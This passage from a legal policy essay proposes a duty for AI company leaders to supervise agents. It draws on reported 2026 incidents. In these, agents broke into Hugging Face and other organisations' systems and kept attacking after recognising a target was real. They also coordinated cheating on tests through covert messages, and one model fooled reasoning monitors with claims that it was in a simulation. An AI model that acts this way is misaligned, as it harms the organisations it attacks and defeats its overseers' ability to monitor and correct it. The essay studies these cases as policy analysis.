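Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period begins after the warnings that matter most for a supervision case. In another lapse, agents had turned an outside wiki into a message board for tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests (Fortune, 2026). In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over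 several weeks.

OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and locked away the model mainly responsible. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

### Government websites and Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI was also responsible for agents that visited US government websites during training and testing. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company disclosed the visits on 25 September, after finding them in a review of its agents' past behaviour. The agents had read public information from the SEC and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC accounts or changed anything.

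Transluce, an independent research lab, said the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on an Education Department website and failed. The lab had come across traces of the agents' activity on the open web and alerted OpenAI, which said it was notifying organisations that might be affected. OpenAI had recently introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour. Three weeks later it disclosed four more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months.

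Responsibility was divided in Anthropic's case. Its Claude models were taking hacking tests in an environment built by Irregular, an outside firm. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

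The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's changes. When an agent tries to escape a test, a new monitor blocks it and alerts a human. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and their prompts must state which systems are off limits. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

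### The agent as a tool

US agency law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. On this view, an AI agent's violation counts as its user's, or as its maker's if the design was at fault.

FINRA's position is similar. In June 2024 it reminded firms that its rules, including Rule 3110 on supervision, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. If a firm uses an AI tool to supervise, for instance to review brokers' emails, its procedures should address the tool's accuracy and reliability. In December 2025 FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested, without creating a new duty, that firms consider restricting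 what agents can do, logging their actions, and deciding when a human must approve them.

Treating an AI agent as a tool works well if a broker tells it to churn an account. The broker committed the violation, and a manager who ignored the exception reports has failed to supervise him. This view works less well when nobody told the agent to churn the account.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the made-up target happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database. If Claude was a tool, it isn't obvious whose. Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, while Irregular built the environment and chose the name. Neither company knew that the environment was online. (The user is easier to identify in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, because the institute was running its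 own test and had deliberately given Claude internet access.)

Whoever the user was, nobody meant to attack a real company. The mistake was failing to contain the test. The real company might well have a civil claim for negligence, but the staff who set up the test probably committed no crime. An executive would then have no violation by a subordinate to answer for, except under rules like Britain's, which start from the firm's own breach.

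In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and it carried on with the attack. The tool view also leaves out this fact, which a supervisor would want to know.

### Judging the act as if a human had done it

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or full legal personhood. They want developers to build agents that refuse to break the laws a human in the same position would have to obey. A court could then ask whether the agent's act would have been a violation if a human had done it. Paul Ohm applied the same idea when he suggested to senators that they replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

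In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that using a leaked login was "arguably unauthorized", then continued. Another held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. If employees had left notes like these, a jury could easily find that the ones who continued knew they had no permission. There would then be an underlying violation, and the dispute would be over whether OpenAI's leaders had taken reasonable steps.

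A model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July, but later withdrew that view and conceded that it had been wrong to rely only on the model's own account of its beliefs.

It changed its mind partly because of an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not change the model's behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody can rerun a human defendant's decision like this, so in one respect an agent's state of mind may be easier to investigate than a person's. But the developer owns the model and has an interest in the answer, so a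 court would want somebody else to run the experiments. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the problem by holding AI to objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Mythos 5 would fail that test. It tried to find money for a phone number so it could open an account and publish the software, and Anthropic accepts that a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. But an objective standard is close to negligence, and hacking law requires more than negligence. Congress would have to change the offence, as the Hawley–Murphy bill reportedly would.

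### Punishing the lack of control itself

Lawmakers could also drop the requirement of an underlying violation, as the CFTC does in Rule 166.3, and sanction a leader for controlling agents badly.

In the case of the government websites, the other two approaches would have little to apply to except a possible attempted break-in. Reading public web pages is not normally a crime for a human, and the Education Department found no effect from the failed hack. But OpenAI found out where its agents had been only long afterwards, and it learned some of the details from outsiders. A rule about control could address that failure before it led to something worse.

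Agency law offers a ready-made list of what control involves. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, anyone who works through an agent is liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. AI agents don't count as agents here, but the list fits the Hugging Face incident surprisingly well:

- **Selecting.** OpenAI gave the test to a very persistent research model. In a training run that contributed to it, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, although OpenAI measured this only afterwards.
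- **Training.** Some of that cheating earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. A brokerage that pays commission on churned trades gives its brokers a similar incentive.
- **Retaining.** OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.
- **Supervising.** OpenAI already had systems that monitored models' reasoning, but they did not cover this test. It believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
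- **Otherwise controlling.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A bank that sets sales targets nobody can meet honestly should expect some of its staff to cheat.

A developer shapes how its AI agents behave far more than an employer shapes how its staff behave, which is a good reason to expect more of the developer.

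A rule about control would encourage judging supervisors in hindsight, since any incident shows that control was imperfect. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions partly by using previously unknown software flaws, and a supervisor can't reasonably be blamed for failing to foresee a particular one. The decision of 27 June is different because staff had the warning at the time. The rule might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old records on its own initiative, and an executive who expects a sanction for whatever turns up has a reason to search less thoroughly.

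Even so, this approach suits leaders better than the alternatives, because it depends on what they did rather than on any intent attributed to the software. The comparison with a human still helps judge how serious a lapse was. Letting agents browse public websites unchecked is a much smaller failure than letting them break into a company's systems.

### One manager and thousands of agents

George Kolar supervised 120 brokers at Dean Witter. OpenAI's July test launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. At 30 seconds per message or file, one person would need almost 600 hours to review them all, which is longer than the episode itself lasted (less than two weeks).

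Other AI systems therefore have to do most of the checking. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed nearly 400 years to review them.

A manager in this position can't watch the agents, but can decide which of them the monitors cover, who receives the alerts and who may stop a run, and can make sure that somebody tests the monitors. Rule 3110 already requires something similar of brokerages, which must assign someone to watch the supervisors. A manager who has done none of this can hardly argue that there were too many agents to supervise.

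Agents can fool the monitors that watch them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, but these would not have caught Mythos 5, because they too accepted its written claims that it was in a simulation. The SEC told Salomon's executives not to rely on an employee's unverified word, and the same advice applies to an agent's claims. Anthropic's separate system that blocks actions as they happen did reliably catch this kind of behaviour, which is an argument for using several monitors that rely on different evidence.

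Human reviewers can also make mistakes. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings about flawed tasks. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. A brokerage that hired brokers faster than it could check their records would have a similar problem.

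Supervisors can also have less time to stop an AI agent than a person. Salomon's executives had weeks to restrain Mozer after he confessed, while OpenAI's agents took control of several systems within about a day of first accessing Hugging Face's servers. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

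In one way, agents are easier to supervise than brokers. Thousands of them may run on the same model, so misconduct by one is a red flag about the rest. A developer can also repeatedly test whether the model will misbehave before relying on it, which a brokerage cannot do with a broker. Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict real behaviour, and it had run no such exercise before the incidents. But a leader who has seen a figure like 30% would struggle to argue later that he had no reason to expect misconduct.

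## How a duty to supervise could be written for AI developers

People who want the leaders of AI companies to be personally liable mostly agree that fining the companies achieves little. They disagree about how much a leader must have known or neglected to be held liable.

### Proposals for personal liability

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) reserves the toughest liability for AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. A company that built such a system would be strictly liable for any harm the system did. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre proposes this because he thinks lawsuits over AI will take years and probably end in fines too small to matter to these companies. He hopes leaders who are personally at risk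 will not build such systems until they can control them.

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He therefore has money in the businesses whose leaders he wants to make liable, though he also expects liability to win them customers' trust. Tsetis (2026), in *Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI*, writes that his own legal exposure kept him awake at night and made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist. He wants consequences for AI leaders who do any of the following:

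- release a system that they know poses serious risks
- underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings
- hide problems from regulators and the public

Tsetis does not say whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. His list is much milder than the law he credits with keeping him careful. Supplements fall under the same Act as John Park's warehouses, so a supplement executive can be guilty of a violation without knowing about it. Tsetis would mostly punish AI leaders for their own knowing misconduct, and only the second item on his list is about supervision.

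The economist Dean Baker would rather use existing law than wait for new rules. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), he compares executives who test AI without proper safeguards to drunk drivers. He says they should face prison if, for example, an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and people die in the crashes. He does not trust the current federal government to regulate AI or prosecute anyone over it, so he looks to the states.

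His analogy works better as an argument for a new law. A drunk driver commits a crime even if he gets home safely, because legislators have set a published limit on alcohol. No statute sets a comparable limit for AI tests, so a state prosecutor would have to wait for a disaster and then fit it to a general offence such as manslaughter. An AI chief executive is also less like the drunk driver than like the owner of a haulage firm whose drivers drink, and a duty to supervise is meant for people in the owner's position.

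### Convicting the company instead

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026), a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new crime for companies. He notes that a company normally commits a crime through a person with a guilty mind, and that the Hugging Face break-in involved no such person. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. The company would escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe takes this structure from a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud.

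*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) supports liability for the company as a group, because thousands of people may contribute to a system without any of them intending or foreseeing the harm. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further than Slabe by proposing that courts decide whether the AI itself had criminal intent and, if so, attribute that intent to the company. Slabe avoids this approach because he doubts that an AI has a state of mind, and because under it a company would be equally guilty whatever safeguards it had.

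His offence works well for cases without a human culprit. A court could also order a convicted company to withdraw a model or to run a compliance programme under supervision, which a damages award cannot do. But the shareholders would pay the fine, and a chief executive who had ignored every warning could keep her job if the board let her.

Legislators can adopt both approaches. Slabe himself led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offences that carry fines in the tens of millions of dollars for employers and up to 25 years in prison for their officers. A corporate offence would also provide the underlying violation that a case against an executive for failing to supervise usually needs.

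### One release under six rules

Suppose a large American developer, incorporated in Delaware, has published a safety framework. It forbids releasing any model that succeeds in more than 20% of simulated attacks on water and power systems, unless the company first adds special safeguards. On 4 March testers record a score of 31%. The chief executive opens a one-page summary from the head of safety that gives the score, the limit and the planned release date, but she takes no action.

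On 15 April, six weeks later, the head of product releases the model without the safeguards. In May criminals use it to disable a city's water treatment plant, and 60 people fall seriously ill. The chief executive could have stopped the release with one email, and under the company's published list of responsibilities she must make sure staff follow the framework.

The company broke California's SB 53 by departing from its own framework, so only the Delaware duty would actually apply to her. The table assumes that lawmakers have extended each of the other five rules to breaches of AI safety frameworks and changed nothing else. Each of the last three columns changes one fact.

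| Rule | She ignored the summary | Nobody sent a summary | She ordered a review and halted the release | An AI agent released the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities statute | Liable | Liable only if she supervised carelessly in other ways | Not liable | Doubtful |
| Head coach rule, 2012 to 2022 | Liable | Liable unless she proves that she monitored her staff | Not liable, if she can prove it | Doubtful |
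| Head coach rule since 2023 | Liable | Liable | Liable, with a lighter penalty | Doubtful |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Guilty | Guilty, though prosecutors might not charge her | Guilty on a literal reading | Guilty |
| Delaware oversight duty | Possibly liable | Not liable, if a reporting system existed | Not liable | Possibly liable |
| Senior Managers regime | Liable | Liable only if the regulator proves that she missed a reasonable step | Not liable | Liable |

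On the original facts, she would be held responsible under almost every rule. Delaware is the exception, because shareholders would have to show that she knowingly neglected her job. They could point out that she opened the summary, and she could answer that she trusted the head of product to respect the limit. The consequences also differ. She might lose her supervisory role under the securities statute, and she might go to prison for up to a year as a responsible officer. In Delaware, the company would receive any damages, probably from its insurers, and the people who fell ill would get nothing.

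If nobody sends her the summary, her responsibility under most of the rules depends on why. She may have told staff to report every crossed limit to her within a day and checked that they did, in which case the head of safety did not follow her instructions. Or she may never have arranged for bad results to reach her, which is careless in someone responsible for the framework. She would have to prove which of these happened under the 2012 coach rule, while the regulator would have to prove it under the securities statute and the British regime.

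In the version with a review, she replies the same day, brings in outside experts and forbids the release until they finish. The head of product releases the model anyway and hides it from her. She is then liable under only the two strictest rules, on the theory that she could have taken away his access to the release system. If she had ordered the review but let the release date stand, she would probably be liable under the negligence rules too, because the SEC expected Salomon's executives to restrict Paul Mozer while they investigated what he had done.

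In the last column, the summary is again ignored, but an AI agent that manages the company's releases puts the model out without being told to. The securities statute requires a violation by "another person", and the coach rules cover staff, so a release by an AI agent may fall outside both. A regulator could try to attribute the release to whoever set up the agent, but that person may have done nothing wrong. The present coach rule might therefore not apply to a careless leader, even though it is the harshest of all the rules towards a careful one. The officer doctrine, the Delaware duty and the British regime avoid this problem because they start from the company's own violation.

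### What a draft would have to settle

A law for AI developers should tie the leader's duty to a breach by the company, whether a person or an AI system caused it. Breaches of the company's published framework are an obvious place to start. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "policy washing" for adopting an AI policy and not carrying it out. A supervision duty would give leaders a personal reason to avoid that, but also a reason to promise very little. Legislators would therefore need to add a short list of breaches that count whatever the framework says, such as skipping a required test or letting agents continue after staff find them in systems they were not supposed to enter.

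The list must cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not after a release. Slabe defines deployment to include internal use for this reason. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that product liability law would not cover such cases.

Slabe's offence requires serious harm, which makes sense for a crime, but a duty to supervise does not need that requirement. The chief executive in the invented case would have been just as careless if no criminal had used the model, and Baker's drunk driver is guilty before he hits anyone. Harm could instead affect the size of the sanction.

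The law also has to specify who answers for what. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every consequential decision have a named owner and a written record of who objected and how the owner responded, completed before anyone acts on the decision. It also proposes giving every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs. In a test that launches tens of thousands of agents, naming an owner for each would be a formality, so naming one for each test run would be more practical.

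In the invented case, the head of product would be responsible for the release. The chief executive would be responsible for the system around it, which means making sure warnings reach her and dealing with the ones that do. The law should state that safety staff do not become supervisors by giving advice or raising an alarm. Otherwise the head of safety could end up in Theodore Urban's position. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep objectors' names out of the public record, so that junior staff can object without being punished.

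The table supports negligence as the standard of fault. If the law required knowledge, as most of Tsetis's examples do, the chief executive would escape liability whenever a summary failed to reach her, and she might hint to staff that she did not want one. If liability were automatic, ordering the review would not have cleared her. Aguirre's gross negligence standard would probably cover six weeks of silence, but might not cover a leader who never set up a reporting channel. It may suit ruinous damages, but it seems too forgiving for a suspension. Prison should require at least recklessness, such as reading the summary and telling the head of product to go ahead anyway.

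Ramakrishnan adds a reason to prefer negligence that applies especially to AI. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. The argument is stronger for an executive, whose own money would run out much sooner.

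Slabe would make the company prove that its precautions were reasonable, because the company has the evidence. It is harder to justify putting that burden on an individual, particularly one who could go to prison. Britain dropped a similar rule for bankers before it took effect. A compromise would require the leader to produce the records of what she did, and the regulator to prove that her actions were not enough.

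The securities statute already contains most of a good defence. It protects a supervisor if the firm had adequate procedures, she carried out her part, and she had no reason to think that others were ignoring theirs. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add that reviewers should judge a decision by what the leader knew at the time, not by how it turned out. They warn that people judged on outcomes avoid risky cases, as a surgeon does when he keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

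Certification could help show that a developer's procedures were adequate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government license private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers who opted in would get protection from tort suits over what users do with their models. Legislators could similarly have courts presume that a certified company's procedures were adequate when judging its leaders. Certifiers might be lenient to win developers' business, a danger Ball tries to guard against. Even rigorous certification should not excuse a chief executive who ignored a specific warning.

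Tsetis points out that AI leaders personally stand to make billions, so a fine would have to be enormous to matter. Losing the power to approve training runs and releases, or to run any frontier developer, would be much harder for them to dismiss. An order removing that power would have to cover control as well as job titles, because a founder who holds most of the votes can give up the title of chief executive and keep giving instructions. AI has no equivalent of the SEC to impose such an order, so a first version of the law would probably have to let a state attorney general ask a court for one.

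A duty built from these choices might read roughly as follows:

> When a developer breaches its safety framework or a listed safety rule, the leader named as responsible for that area is liable if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach, whether a person or an AI system caused it. Reasonable steps include making sure that test results above a limit reach the leader promptly, and acting on them.

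The chief executive would be liable for ignoring the summary, whether the head of product or an agent then released the model. She would not be liable if she had ordered the review and halted the release. If no summary arrived, her liability would depend on whether she had set up a reliable way for such results to reach her.

### No settled standard of care

A branch manager at a brokerage can look up what careful supervision involves, but AI developers have been testing for dangerous capabilities for only a few years, and experts still disagree about which tests are worth running. A leader might therefore learn what the law required only by being punished for not doing it, much as Catalano says securities supervisors do.

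American courts have applied negligence law to young technologies before. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper argues that courts can similarly find evidence of reasonable practice in voluntary standards, including the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

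The companies have also begun to set a standard themselves by promising controls and board committees at the White House in September 2026. Their commitment includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Ramakrishnan suggests a more concrete test for catastrophes, based on whether the developer left out a specific precaution that a comparable rival was using and whether that precaution might have prevented the harm.

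Some proposed standards would be of little use to an individual. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, treats a catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A chief executive who believes her model will help cure cancer could justify almost any decision on that basis, and a hostile regulator could condemn the same decisions.

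The objection is therefore serious when the question is how much testing is enough, but it has little force when a company has set its own limit, measured a result above it and released the model anyway. A first version of the duty could focus on companies that exceed their own limits in this way, and expand as standards develop.

### Foreign competition

Another worry is that cautious American leaders will lose to Chinese ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the White House's earlier approach as fast innovation "without guardrails in a bid to beat China", but by May 2026 the government was signing agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

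A duty to supervise would not restrict what a company may build. In the invented case, reading a page and sending an email would have taken the chief executive a few minutes. The review would have taken longer, perhaps weeks, but the company had already promised not to release such a model without extra safeguards. The competitive disadvantage comes mostly from the limits themselves, so someone who thinks they are too strict should argue for changing them openly rather than letting leaders ignore them.

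The duty might even ease the pressure to rush among American companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each developer can slow itself down but not its rivals. A chief executive who holds back a model today may lose customers to one who doesn't. If both executives could lose their jobs for releasing a model past its limit, holding back would be less of a disadvantage.

This reply does not work for companies abroad. An American court could restrict a foreign developer's business in the United States, but it would struggle to remove that developer's chief executive. No developer, American or foreign, can withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. An international agreement could narrow the gap, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other before, when Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors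 in 1987. Without such an agreement, the duty would protect people mainly from carelessness at American companies. That protection would still be worth having, since American developers' agents carried out several of the known break-ins of 2026.

### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's objection is harder to answer. A company that tests its model and finds a danger creates evidence that victims can use to show that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk. Knowing of the risk can also expose the company to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. The company therefore has a financial reason not to test, or not to record the results.

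Makers of other dangerous products have a similar incentive, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks such regulation of AI is weak, while society depends on developers to discover risks that few outsiders can study. He thinks strict liability would not solve the problem, because companies would still want to avoid evidence of what caused the harm.

His argument is about companies, but individual leaders have the same incentive. The 4 March summary is the best evidence against the chief executive, and an executive who knows this might praise openness in public and tell the head of safety to raise problems only by phone.

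Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make a company pay extra damages if it injures someone and had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. They could also make its officers and directors personally liable for the harm from certain catastrophes if the company had not used competent, independent evaluators. Leaders would then be at greater risk if they had not looked for problems.

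Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, and he is probably right. Those penalties apply only after an injured person has won a lawsuit, and officers are liable only after a catastrophe. A leader who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or expects to have left by then, will not worry much about it. Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer already facing ruinous claims may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks in advance, with independent experts or officials checking that they do it properly.

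A duty to supervise has to come with rules on testing and reporting, because otherwise a leader can gain by not asking about problems. She gains much less if the law requires certain tests and requires results above a limit to go to the chief executive, the board and an outside body within days. Skipping a test would itself be a breach she could answer for, and the outside body would have its own copy of the results.

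Such requirements work only for dangers somebody has already thought of. They would not have covered a voluntary search like the one that found Anthropic's break-ins. To keep such searches worthwhile, the duty should include leniency for problems a company finds and reports promptly, unless its leader had already ignored a warning about them.
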